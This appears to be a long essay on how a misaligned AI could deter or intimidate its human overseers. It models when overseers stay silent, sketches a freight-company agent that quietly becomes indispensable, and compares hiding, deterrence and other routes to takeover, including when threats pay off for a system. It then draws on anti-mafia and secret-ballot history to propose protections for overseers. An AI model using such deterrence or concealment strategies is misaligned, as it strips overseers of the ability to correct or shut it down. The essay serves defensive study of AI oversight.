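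So far, the evidence that such a gap can last is weak. The AI Security Institute noticed its agents' misconduct within three days, even without live monitoring. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI developers quickly tightened their restrictions after agents escaped from tests that summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the systems' capabilities. A system would need months or years to make itself hard to remove, and people who had noticed the problem would have to stay silent for all that time.

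### Power that no longer depends on fear

A system that had to keep frightening people to stay in power would always be at risk from anyone brave enough to defy it. Its position would be safer if people came to depend on it.

In the starting example of the reporting condition, the overseer reports only if p, the chance that reporting makes a difference, is above 0.15. If the danger of retaliation disappears, only the effort of reporting discourages her, and she reports if p is above 0.05. But if her organisation now relies on the system so heavily that p is only 0.04, she still stays silent. The system could therefore use threats to prevent reports until it became indispensable, and then stop threatening anyone.

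An AI system can be indispensable without its power being permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Deterrence can work when regaining control is still possible, because people may be too afraid of the consequences to try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By this test, an organisation that could replace a system after six weeks of disruption is not permanently disempowered, even if its directors are very reluctant to do so.

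Christiano describes how a position that is hard to reverse could become permanent. He imagines AI systems doing most of the work and most of the monitoring of other AI systems. While a takeover looks hopeless, each system has a reason to behave, because the others would stop it. If humans start to lose control, for example during a war, more systems may expect a takeover to succeed and join in. Officials could contribute to this loss of control if they were too frightened to correct the first failures.

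The last premise, that deterrence could secure lasting power, has the least evidence. Nobody has seen an AI system keep its position against people determined to remove it. Ordinary events would also weaken its hold, as new staff arrive who have never been threatened, competitors offer replacements, and developers retire old models. In Kuran's account of revolutions, power that depends on people hiding their opposition can collapse within months, which is another reason for doubt.

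### A scenario without an attack

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to plan deliveries, and the agent has begun to pursue ends of its own.

| Month | What happens | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | An analyst notices that the agent is buying more computing capacity than its work needs. She remembers that it also helps to write her performance review, and says nothing. | She mentions the purchases to her team, which stops them and investigates |
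| 5 | A colleague asks for an audit of the agent. Soon afterwards, it reports his late paperwork, and he loses a promotion. The report is accurate. | He tells the others what he asked for and what happened next |
| 9 | The company disbands the team that used to plan deliveries by hand. Their manager has doubts, but nobody else has objected. | The manager objects, and the company keeps the team and reviews the agent |
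| 14 | An outside auditor accepts the agent's own summary instead of the full records, because she doesn't want to lose an important client. | She insists on seeing the records |
| 20 | The directors ask whether they could do without the agent. They learn that deliveries would stop for six weeks, and postpone the decision. | One person's objection is probably no longer enough |

No event in the table would count as an attack, and each has an innocent explanation. The analyst's fear might be unfounded, because the agent has never threatened her. The company would have lost almost nothing by acting on her objection in month 2, but by month 20 it would lose six weeks of deliveries.

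The agent has still gained power over only one company, whose directors could decide to accept the disruption. It would need to reach a similar position in many organisations, or in one that many others depend on. Spreading makes discovery more likely. If the same thing happened at 100 companies, and each had a 5 per cent chance of exposing it within a year, the chance of at least one exposure would be more than 99 per cent. The first exposure would protect the other 99 companies only if they recognised their own situation in the exposed case, and they might mistake that case for a dispute about a promotion.

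### Whether another route would work better

A capable system might do better to hide, or to make people like it, than to threaten its overseers. A threat reveals to overseers that something is wrong (the attribution dilemma), whereas a hidden or popular system gives them no reason to act.

| Route to power | Why overseers don't stop it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | They don't know anything is wrong | One discovery |
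| Persuasion | They think the system should continue | Evidence that changes their minds |
| Deterrence | They expect to suffer for acting | One person who speaks up and gets a response |
| Force | They can't | Stronger force, if anyone has it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Each of them would lose out to competitors by acting alone | Agreement among the competitors |

Some evidence supports this objection. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents pressed AI reviewers to approve requests that deserved rejection. Coercion changed the fewest decisions and deception the most. People may be easier to frighten than those AI reviewers, however.

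In Saklakov's model, a system can only cooperate with people or confront them, and confrontation always succeeds. Adding threats to the model suggests when a system would be likely to use them. Suppose a successful threat cuts the chance of shutdown to 0.1 per cent per step, making the system's position worth 91, and a failed threat leads to immediate shutdown, which is worth 0.

- A well-hidden system that already faces only a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown has nothing to gain from a threat and 91 to lose.
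- A system that faces a 1 per cent chance has a position worth about 50, so a threat pays only if it works more than 55 per cent of the time.
- A system that people have discovered, and that faces a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, has a position worth only 2. A threat pays even if it works just 3 per cent of the time.

On these figures, deterrence is mainly a last resort for a system that has failed to stay hidden. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, for example, the model was only hours from being wiped. Hiding and deterrence can also work together, since a system that has deceived nearly everyone only needs to deter the few people it hasn't deceived.

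Popularity can produce deterrence too. If many people depend on a system or are fond of it, they may turn on anyone who tries to restrict it, and overseers may hold back for fear of a backlash. The system wouldn't have to threaten anyone, or even know that its overseers were afraid.

A stronger version of the objection is that an AI capable enough to keep power wouldn't need to make threats, and one clumsy enough to make them would get caught. This probably rules out many scenarios that depend on open threats. It is less convincing for the freight company, where the pressure was quieter and nobody could prove that the agent had done anything wrong.

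### Attention and the off switch

Intimidation also draws attention and sometimes backfires. The attack on Shambaugh made an obscure software agent notorious. But attention doesn't always lead people to remove the system. Developers carried on after the blackmail experiments, much as Christiano had predicted, although Anthropic also changed its training. Hall reports that security experts want the recorded incidents to lead to tighter oversight, not panic. Overseers who share that view may tighten a system's restrictions after a first offence but leave it running.

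Developers can switch systems off quickly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and how Anthropic disabled both for every customer within hours. Many of those customers presumably relied on the models, so reliance doesn't always prevent a shutdown.

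The episode is good evidence that wide use doesn't automatically protect a system from removal. But the government and Anthropic were not afraid of the models, and a frightened official might not have given the order. A developer also couldn't shut down copies on computers it doesn't control. The episode suggests that a lasting gap is less likely for systems that a developer hosts itself, if somebody is willing to give the order.

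Retraining a system that makes threats might not stop it from making them. Christiano doesn't know whether correcting a system for misbehaving is more likely to teach it not to misbehave or to avoid only the misbehaviour that people are likely to detect. If a developer trained a system only on examples of blatant threats, the system might learn to prefer deniable ones. Anthropic's success with training that contained no examples of blackmail is more encouraging.

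### People who use AI to intimidate

People may be a more likely danger than a misaligned AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Today, even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them and help that person watch the public and target political opponents.

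Surveillance and targeting would raise q, the chance of retaliation in the reporting condition, for the opponents who remained. Replacing all of a department's human employees would instead remove the need for deterrence there, because no one would be left to blow the whistle.

A human intimidator has several advantages over a misaligned AI. People have sought power through fear for centuries, so their motive needs no special argument. They can offer pardons, jobs and money that will keep their value, which makes their assurances easier to believe. They may also control the AI's off switch, in which case their opponents could not rely on shutting it down, the main remedy against a misaligned system. However, the police can arrest a human intimidator, and other people can remove them from office.

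Nearly all the evidence on intimidation concerns human attackers. Davidson and colleagues' argument doesn't require AI to have its own goals, though it does require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, when they wrote. For the next few years, it seems reasonable to worry more about people who use AI to frighten overseers than about AI systems that do so for their own purposes.

Davidson and colleagues point out that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later seize power themselves. They think people are less likely to rely on an obviously misaligned system, which gives a system seeking human allies another reason not to make open threats.

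A misaligned AI could also benefit from deterrence in a more ordinary situation than a coup, such as when an executive punishes employees who criticise a profitable AI product. If the product happens to be misaligned, the executive has silenced its overseers without the system having threatened anyone. An investigation of the system alone would find no evidence of the deterrence.

### Whether institutions would adapt in time

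In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Slow change would make it harder for a system to become indispensable. If a company takes five years to hand over its planning, people have five years to object, and the company will probably still employ some who remember the old way of working.

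Some researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Keeping hundreds of people quiet for years would also be messy, with no easy way to check progress, so today's agents would probably do it badly.

But slow organisations are also slow to respond to warnings. In the earlier example, ten overseers whose reports got a response one time in four were more likely than not to achieve nothing for a year. Institutions also find it harder to adapt to deterrence than to most hazards, such as accidents, because they learn from what people tell them and deterrence can leave staff too frightened to complain.

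Kapoor and colleagues say that existing institutions need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the freight company, resilience could mean keeping a few people who can plan deliveries by hand. If that cut the disruption from six weeks to three days, the directors would have much less reason to postpone their decision in month 20, even if everyone had been too frightened to speak until then.

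### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without an adversary. Kulveit and colleagues say that people keep economies and governments in line with their interests explicitly, for example by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike. People also do this implicitly, because economies and governments need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers and so can't neglect them completely. Kulveit and colleagues use states that live on oil revenue to show what happens when this need weakens. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

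If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence could shrink even without a threat or an AI system that seeks power. People might still be rich and hold elections, but politicians might rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws and advise on which to pass. In a worse case, people might struggle to afford land or energy because AI systems could use them more profitably.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly distinguishes people passively ceding control from AI systems actively undermining it. Deterrence has features of both, since the system acts to make people afraid and the people themselves then sign the approval or let the deadline pass.

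Deterrence could speed up gradual disempowerment by silencing the people most likely to object to each step. Replacing a team with AI usually requires somebody's approval, and a manager who is afraid to ask questions will give it sooner. Gradual disempowerment could also make deterrence easier, because each replacement leaves fewer people to frighten. In the earlier example, cutting the number of informed people from ten to two raised the chance that everyone stayed silent for a year from 9 to 62 per cent, even though nobody became more afraid.

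*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats societal drift and the behaviour of a single AI system as independent routes to the same result, in which people keep formal authority that has no force. It concludes that the result should concern people more than the route. That is reasonable for judging how bad the result would be, but how to prevent it depends on the route. Protecting whistleblowers could help an employee who fears what an agent knows about her, but it does little for a company that replaces its staff because its competitors have done so. An agreement among competitors could ease that pressure, though it does little for the employee.

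People could easily mistake deterrence for ordinary competitive pressure. In both cases, AI systems take on more work, fewer people object, and removing the systems becomes more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. Both measures would be useful warnings, but they could rise in the same way whether people were afraid of the systems or trying to keep up with competitors.

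An organisation could learn more by having outsiders ask employees in confidence why they approved each step, on a channel the AI system can't read. Employees under competitive pressure would talk about costs and rivals, while frightened ones might describe what happened to a colleague. If objections rose sharply after the organisation moved performance reviews and private messages out of the system's reach, fear probably explained part of the earlier silence. If nothing changed, fear would be a less likely explanation, though some employees might have given up.

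## Institutions that have withstood intimidation

Magistrates, voters and town councillors have had to act under threat of eviction, lawsuits or death, and some of their institutions held out, at least for a time. None of these institutions faced an AI system, and most changed several things at once, so their histories are more useful for identifying possible protections than for measuring how much each one helps.

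Each of these protections has to lower q, L or c, or raise p, in the reporting condition pV > c + qL, so they can be sorted by which term they change. The table uses invented amounts and starts from the case in which q has doubled to 0.2 and the overseer stays silent.

| Protection | What changes | pV | c + qL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20 | 25 | Stays silent |
| Anonymity | q falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 20 | 15 | Acts |
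| Insurance or legal defence | L falls from 100 to 50 | 20 | 15 | Acts |
| An automatic duty, which leaves her little to decide | c falls from 5 to 1 | 20 | 21 | Stays silent |
| Guaranteed follow-up | p rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 30 | 25 | Acts |

The automatic duty fails here because the effort of acting was not this overseer's main problem. It would help someone more if she had to write a long justification before she could act.

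### Where intimidation worked

In 2002, the guerrilla group FARC threatened mayors across Colombia, and 222 out of 463 resigned (Daniele and Dipoppa, 2016). The pressure on local politicians in Italy is usually less severe. *Mafia, Elections and Violence Against Politicians*, the paper that cites the Colombian case, counts 1,111 attacks on Italian local politicians between 2010 and 2014, excluding 2012 because that year's records were poor. Most were arson or threatening letters, and only two were murders.

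In Sicily, Calabria and Campania, where organised crime is strongest, the chance of an attack in a given town rose by 9 percentage points in the month after a local election, compared with towns elsewhere. The rise was 15.5 points where a new government took office, and there was no rise where voters re-elected the mayor. Every town in the sample had suffered at least one attack, so the figures for a typical town would be lower.

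The timing makes sense because a new Italian mayor has to appoint a team and present a programme within 45 days, and criminals don't yet know how the mayor will respond to them. The effect shrank when Daniele and Dipoppa measured it over the first two or three months, and disappeared over longer periods. If AI overseers are similar, they may need the most protection in their first weeks, when they have the fewest allies.

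Daniele and Dipoppa measured when attacks happen, while Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2018), in *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, come closer to measuring whether they succeed. They found that homicides rose by 16 per cent in the same three regions in the year before national elections, compared with the rest of Italy. The Sicilian Mafia traditionally opposed left-wing parties, and each additional political murder in a town before an election reduced the Left's vote share there by about 2.4 percentage points.

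The murders also affected politicians who had not been attacked. Alesina and colleagues searched 8,833 speeches by members of parliament from Sicily for words such as "Mafia". Most Mafia murders led politicians to talk about the Mafia more, but murders of politicians and activists led them to talk about it less. Their estimates imply that one more political murder reduced mentions by about 0.09 per 1,000 words, from an average of 0.53, a fall they describe as a full standard deviation. Left-wing members, who had the most to fear, reacted most strongly.

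The two studies disagree about whether violence comes before or after elections. Alesina and colleagues suggest that the Mafia could try to influence national elections because it already knew where the parties stood. In local elections, they suggest, it made more sense to wait and see who won, because three-quarters of local politicians belonged to small local lists.

Violence was also greatest where it was most likely to change the outcome. Between 1993 and 2004, when Italy elected most members of parliament in single districts, the extra pre-election homicides in mafia regions were concentrated in provinces with many close races. A five-member committee that decides by majority has the same weakness. If two members always vote to stop a system and two always vote to keep it running, an intimidator needs to frighten only the fifth.

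### Palermo's anti-mafia pool

In 1980, Palermo's chief prosecutor, Gaetano Costa, wanted to proceed against 55 people in a heroin-trafficking network. Nearly all his colleagues refused to sign the papers, so he signed them himself. News of this leaked from his office, and that August the Mafia shot him dead near his home.

Rocco Chinnici, who ran the investigating office at Palermo's court, responded to such dangers by having a small group of magistrates work together. They shared what they knew, and each signed the important orders, so that no order singled out one magistrate as the person to kill. Dovizio (2026), in *E cadde Sua Eccellenza l’Omertà*, traces the idea to investigations of terrorism. Gian Carlo Caselli, who had investigated the Red Brigades in Turin, helped to design the group, according to the University of Trieste's *Gian Carlo Caselli*.

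The Mafia killed Chinnici with a car bomb in July 1983. Antonino Caponnetto came from Florence to replace him and formalized the "antimafia pool" (Scaturro, 2022, *Once Upon a Time in Palermo*). The inquiry continued and led to the "maxi-trial", which opened in February 1986 with 475 defendants and ended in December 1987 with 346 convictions, including 19 life sentences, and 114 acquittals. Italy's highest court upheld the convictions in January 1992.

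Members of the pool told the newspaper la Repubblica that killing Chinnici was the Mafia's worst mistake ever. They had a motive to say so on the eve of the trial, but his death clearly didn't end the inquiry. President Sergio Mattarella, quoted in PAMI's *Istituzioni contro le mafie*, also credits Chinnici's methods with improving the exchange of information and says his successors relied on his work to complete the trial.

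Sharing knowledge keeps p from collapsing after an attack, because the survivors can finish the case. It can also lower q by giving an attacker less reason to strike. Suppose stopping an inquiry is worth 100 to a criminal group, and the arrests and public anger after a murder set the group back 30. Killing the only magistrate who understands the case leaves the group 70 better off. If several magistrates understand it, killing one may only delay the inquiry. If that delay is worth 20, the group ends up 10 worse off.

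This calculation leaves out revenge. The pool protected the inquiry much better than it protected the people who ran it. In May 1992, four months after the final ruling, the Mafia blew up the motorway near Capaci as Giovanni Falcone, the pool's best-known member, drove past. The bomb killed Falcone, his wife, who was also a magistrate, and three bodyguards, according to the Direzione Investigativa Antimafia's *Big Bang*. In July, another bomb killed Paolo Borsellino and five of his police escort.

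Falcone's work continued after his death. In March 1991, he compiled an indictment accusing several Mafia bosses of ordering a series of political murders. Scaturro reports that the trial opened three months before Falcone's death and that the court convicted the bosses in April 1995. After the two bombings, Caselli asked for a transfer to Palermo, where he led the prosecutors for seven years.

Some of the pool's knowledge was harder to share. Tommaso Buscetta, the Mafia boss whose testimony revealed how the organisation worked, would speak only to Falcone, who took notes and went through them with the other magistrates at his villa outside Palermo. Borsellino's red notebook disappeared after the explosion that killed him. Lavialibera's *Anti-mafia commission attempts to shed light on the killing of Paolo Borsellino* reports that his family says the loss damaged the investigation into his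 death. If an AI evaluator keeps her suspicions in a private file, they could also be lost, even if she only resigns.

The pool was only one cause of the convictions. A 1982 law had made it a crime to belong to a mafia-type association and allowed the state to confiscate members' property. A war inside the Mafia had also given men on the losing side, such as Buscetta, a reason to talk. The state also spent heavily on protection, including a bunker courtroom and, by Dovizio's count, 2,000 officers patrolling the city.

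### How the pool came apart

Ordinary administrative decisions weakened the pool, which two murders had failed to do. After four years of living under protection, Caponnetto went home to Florence, expecting Falcone to succeed him, according to Casa Italiana NYU. The council that governs Italy's judges instead followed its rule of promoting by seniority and chose Antonino Meli, who had little experience of Mafia cases. Meli assigned Mafia cases like any others, so the pool's members soon had a lot of unrelated work, and Mafia cases went to magistrates who knew less about them.

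By then, the novelist Leonardo Sciascia had published an article attacking "anti-Mafia professionals", citing Borsellino's promotion over an older colleague as an example. Caselli later wrote that opponents of the pool exploited the article for years, and that Sciascia had admitted to being badly informed. The accusation was hard to answer because specialists do gain influence from their subject. AI safety staff may face the same charge whenever they warn about a danger their jobs depend on.

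Seniority rules are sensibly meant to stop politicians from promoting their friends, but this one let the council dismantle the pool without deciding to. In 1991, Falcone, by then at the justice ministry, helped to rebuild the arrangement in law, with specialised anti-mafia offices in 26 cities and a national office to coordinate them. Because the arrangement was now law, a chief prosecutor could no longer abolish it by changing how cases were assigned.

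An AI company could weaken its safety team in much the same way, by assigning the team's members to other projects. If one manager decides whether the team exists and whether it can access records, an intimidator has to persuade only that person. A manager who just wants to balance the workload could do as much damage.

### The secret ballot in Chile

Before 1958, each Chilean political party printed its own ballots, so anyone watching could tell which party's ballot a voter had asked for. Many farm workers, called *inquilinos*, lived on their employer's estate under better conditions than they could find elsewhere. A landlord who disliked how they voted could evict them. In 1958, Chile introduced a single official ballot that listed every party.

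*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. The right-wing parties, which most landlords supported, lost 16.2 percentage points in districts with few inquilinos and 30.3 points in districts with many. In the province of Colchagua, their vote share fell from 70.2 to 22.5 per cent.

Other changes in those years could explain part of the difference, including the rise of the Christian Democrats, who appealed to rural voters. However, Baland and Robinson allowed for separate trends in each province. Their strongest evidence is that districts with many inquilinos voted further to the right than other districts before the reform, but not after it.

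Land prices provide further evidence, because buyers had apparently been paying for workers' votes as well as the land itself. Baland and Robinson later estimated that political control had accounted for 25 per cent of the value of land in Chile before 1958. Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, quotes their finding that prices fell by about 26 per cent where landlords had the most dependent workers.

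The secret ballot removes the connection between a vote and its punishment. If a landlord can't tell how anyone voted, harm is as likely after one vote as after another (q₁ equals q₀), so his threat has no effect, however large L is. Voters also can't prove how they voted, so they can't sell their votes.

Small details can ruin a ballot's secrecy. Baland and Robinson describe nominally secret elections in nineteenth-century Germany, where voters had to get their ballots from the candidates or their agents, and in France, where officials could recognise ballots by the size, colour or thickness of the paper. If members of an AI safety board voted by ticking a box, they would reveal less about themselves than they would in a written report, but if all five voted the same way, the result would reveal every vote.

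A secret ballot also can't prevent collective punishment. A landlord who evicted every worker after a result he disliked would still frighten them, though he would lose his workforce.

### Judges without faces

Colombia's drug traffickers killed so many judges that in 1991 the country began trying drug and terrorism cases before judges whose names it kept secret. Peru did the same for terrorism and treason cases in 1992. Some Peruvian judges sat behind one-way mirrors and spoke through equipment that distorted their voices. Peru ended the practice in 1997 and Colombia in 1999.

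Anonymity did not always protect Colombia's "faceless" judges. In September 1992, gunmen in Medellín killed one of them, Myriam Rocío Vélez, who was handling a case against the trafficker Pablo Escobar. Court staff, lawyers and police could all learn a judge's identity, and a judge who believed she was anonymous might take fewer precautions.

The bigger objection to hiding judges' identities is that it made trials unfair. In 1997, the United Nations Human Rights Committee concluded that Peru's system didn't guarantee that judges, who might be serving soldiers, were independent or impartial. Two years later, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that defendants who didn't know who was judging them couldn't tell whether that person was competent or had a conflict of interest. Peru eventually released several hundred people it had convicted or charged under its terrorism laws and later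 recognised as innocent.

Faceless judges also produced convictions that didn't last. A secret military court sentenced Abimael Guzmán, the leader of the Shining Path guerrillas, to life in prison in 1992. Peru later had to try him again, and in 2006 a civilian court with named judges gave him the same sentence. The Palermo judges worked under their own names and acquitted about a quarter of the defendants. Dovizio notes that even Sciascia accepted that the maxi-trial had respected the defendants' rights.

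These objections apply less to someone who only raises an alarm. If an anonymous evaluator says that a system has copied itself to another server, others can check the server, so it hardly matters who she is. But if an anonymous panel orders a company to withdraw its main product, the company can fairly expect to know that no competitor sits on the panel. A trusted body could check members for conflicts of interest while keeping their names secret, but anyone who gained influence over that body would know whom to threaten.

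### Anonymous juries

American courts sometimes withhold jurors' names when they fear that a defendant will threaten or bribe the jurors. An early example was the 1977 trial of the heroin dealer Leroy Barnes in New York. Jurors are easier to keep anonymous than judges because they serve for only one case and have no professional reputation that could identify them.

Keeping jurors anonymous has drawbacks. Lawyers learn less about possible bias when they choose the jury, and jurors may conclude that the defendant is dangerous. Judges often try to prevent that conclusion by giving jurors a harmless reason for the anonymity, such as keeping reporters away.

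Anonymity also works only if the person it protects wants to stay hidden. In 1987, an anonymous jury in New York acquitted the Mafia boss John Gotti of racketeering. Prosecutors later proved that a juror, George Pape, had sold his vote for $60,000. Hiding his name didn't prevent this because he wanted to be found. And since the verdict had to be unanimous, the acquittal proved that Pape had voted as agreed.

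### Making retaliation less costly

The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. Lawyers call a lawsuit a SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") if its purpose is to wear down a critic more than to win.

California passed a law in 1992 against lawsuits meant to deter people from speaking on public issues. A defendant can ask the court to dismiss a claim that arises from such speech, and the plaintiff then has to show early on that the claim has a reasonable chance of succeeding. If the plaintiff can't, the court dismisses the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. A 2024 European Union directive also provides for early dismissal, but only in cases with a cross-border element.

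Such a law could help the safety researcher who stayed silent because she had a 40 per cent chance of being sued. If early dismissal cut the cost of her defence from 40 to 10, her total expected cost would fall from 21 to 9 and she would report. The law might also lower q, since companies have less reason to sue if the case will end quickly at their expense.

Protection from lawsuits can also shield people who do harm. In 2003, California's legislature narrowed its law providing this protection after companies had used it against ordinary consumer claims, which the legislature called "a disturbing abuse" of the law. Legal insurance can also be misused, because an overseer who pays nothing for a careless accusation has less reason to check it. An insurer could reduce this problem by covering only people who had evidence for their accusations, but then an overseer who was unsure of her evidence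 would again be afraid to speak.

Money also can't replace everything an overseer might lose. An insurer can cover her legal fees and salary, but it can't make up for the release of her private messages or a threat to her children.

### Duties and follow-up

A duty to act can make an overseer's decision easier and spare her from having to justify it. It can also remove the reason to threaten her. If a failed safety test automatically stops a release, frightening the person who reads out the result achieves nothing. Alesina and colleagues found no clear rise in homicides before elections under Italy's Fascist dictatorship, when votes decided nothing. This fits the idea that violence is less likely when it can't change a decision, but their estimate for those years is very imprecise, and the regime's fight against the Mafia could also explain the result.

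A legal duty to act is a weaker safeguard. Italy's constitution obliges prosecutors to bring criminal proceedings, but Costa's colleagues still refused to sign. Prosecutors must first judge whether there is enough evidence, and a frightened prosecutor can decide that there isn't. An AI developer could avoid this discretion by setting a measurable limit in advance, but the people who choose the limit or run the test would then become the targets of intimidation. A fixed limit also produces false alarms because it can't account for unforeseen circumstances.

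The histories of two Mafia informants show the effect of follow-up most clearly. According to a 1986 newspaper article that Dovizio reprints, Leonardo Vitale, a minor mafioso, described much of the organisation to the authorities in 1973. They thought he was mad, and he spent ten years in a psychiatric prison. The Mafia murdered him a few months after his release. Anyone who had watched this happen would have put p close to zero. Buscetta gave a fuller account in 1984, and by then a group of magistrates was ready to check it against bank records and wiretaps. Buscetta was also more senior and knew more, so the magistrates' readiness explains only part of the difference.

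An organisation that guarantees follow-up on every report needs staff to do it, and anyone who wants to exhaust the organisation can send it hundreds of reports. A promise to give every report a brief first check within a week is easier to keep than a promise to investigate each one fully.

### Five overseers

The number of people who have to speak up matters as much as how well each of them is protected. Suppose five overseers know that a system is dangerous, and fear silences each of them with a probability of 0.5, roughly the share of Colombian mayors who resigned. If their fears are independent, the chance that all five stay silent is 1/32, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 0.97. That chance falls to 0.5 if their fears are fully correlated, because then either all five speak or none does.

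| People who must speak to stop the system | Chance if fears are independent | Chance if fears are fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| A majority | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.5 |

An organisation that lets any one overseer stop the system does far better than one that requires agreement, but only if the overseers don't all fear the same thing. In most teams, fears are partly shared. Suppose that each of five overseers has a 0.5 chance of speaking up, and that in one case in five a shared scare makes them all choose the same way, while in the rest they decide independently. The chance that at least one speaks up is then about 0.88. Doubling the team to ten raises it only to 0.90, whereas keeping five overseers and making shared scares half as common raises it to 0.92.

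Overseers are less likely to share a fear if they have different employers, live in different places and don't all use the same AI system for their email. Caponnetto and Caselli may have helped Palermo in this way, since they came from cities where the Mafia had less power over them. However, the speeches in the Italian parliament show that distance isn't always enough, because one murder could quieten politicians all over Sicily.

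### Who may stop a system and who must approve it

Giving every overseer the power to stop a system doesn't help if they all stay silent. An organisation can deal with this by requiring overseers to approve the system's continued use. If there are five, for example, all of them might have to sign a form each month. As with permissions that lapse by default, a misaligned system would then have to make all five act, rather than just deter them from acting. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each signature, it would get all five about 3 per cent of the time.

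This protection disappears if signing becomes a habit. An overseer who has signed 20 identical forms may find it easier to sign the next one than to explain why she hasn't. The form should therefore require information she can get only by checking, such as the result of a test she ran herself.

However, such rules also let one mistaken, absent or malicious person stop a useful system. Suppose each of the five has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given month. If one alarm is enough, the system will stop needlessly in about 23 per cent of months. Requiring two alarms cuts this to about 2 per cent, but lowers the chance of stopping a dangerous system from 97 to 81 per cent, even if the overseers' fears are independent. A compromise is to let one alarm pause the system for a few days while other people investigate, and require a second person's agreement to extend the pause.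 Even a short pause could be dangerous if the system runs a hospital or a power grid, so the organisation would need a backup before it could safely give anyone this power.

People who raise alarms also need different protection from people who approve a system's continued use. Many people should be able to raise an alarm, and they can do it anonymously because someone else will check what they say. Approvers should be named, since others need to know whether they are competent and who pays them. They will be more exposed to threats, so they need more legal defence and physical security.

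Whoever appoints the approvers could still control their decisions. If a chief executive chooses all five and can replace any who refuse to sign, the chief executive in effect decides alone. Fixed terms and separate appointing bodies would make this harder, but they would also make it harder to remove an approver who was incompetent or had taken a bribe. An independent panel should therefore be able to dismiss an approver for stated reasons, but not for refusing to sign.

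## How well the bodies that oversee AI are protected

Apart from the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, hardly any of today's overseers have had to withstand intimidation by an AI system, so the available evidence is how they have coped with pressure from people. In the cases in this section, companies, political committees, governments and individuals applied the pressure, usually giving a lawful reason. A misaligned system would have different means of applying pressure, but the overseers would have the same employers, budgets and legal rights.

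| Overseers | What they can do | What they depend on | Protection they have | Protection they lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff in AI companies | Find faults, object, sometimes delay a release | Their employer, for pay and access | Whistleblower law, anonymous internal channels | Independence, and real anonymity in small teams |
| Outside evaluators | Test systems and publish results | Companies' permission | A separate employer | A right of access |
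| Government institutes | Test systems and advise ministers | Ministers and companies' cooperation | Public salaries and government lawyers | Power to stop a release |
| Regulators | Demand information, impose fines | Legislation, budgets, political support | Legal powers and duties | Insulation from politicians |
| Legislators | Write the rules | Votes and campaign money | A public platform and many colleagues | Anonymity |
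| Journalists and campaigners | Publicise problems | Sources and donors | Free-speech law, early dismissal of some lawsuits | Money for lawyers, access to records |
| Volunteer code reviewers | Refuse code | Spare time | Code stays out until someone approves it | An employer, insurer or lawyer |

### Safety staff: three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

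OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

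Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason she heard for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to three of the company's oversight bodies, says she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. It adds that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

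Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. Mishandling confidential information is a normal ground for firing someone, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details. But the three describe specific events that OpenAI could contradict, and its public statements don't address them.

Their former colleagues have to judge the risk anyway. The overseer from earlier knew of 20 people who had reported problems, two of whom suffered retaliation, and she stays silent once her estimate of q reaches 0.15. If she adds these three cases and thinks there is an even chance that they were retaliation, her estimate rises to 3.5 in 23, or just over 0.15. She then stays silent even though she isn't convinced that OpenAI did anything wrong. If better evidence lowered that chance to one in five, her estimate would be 2.6 in 23, or about 0.11, and she would still report. A company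 that can't publish its reasons could reduce such fears by letting someone the staff trust examine the evidence.

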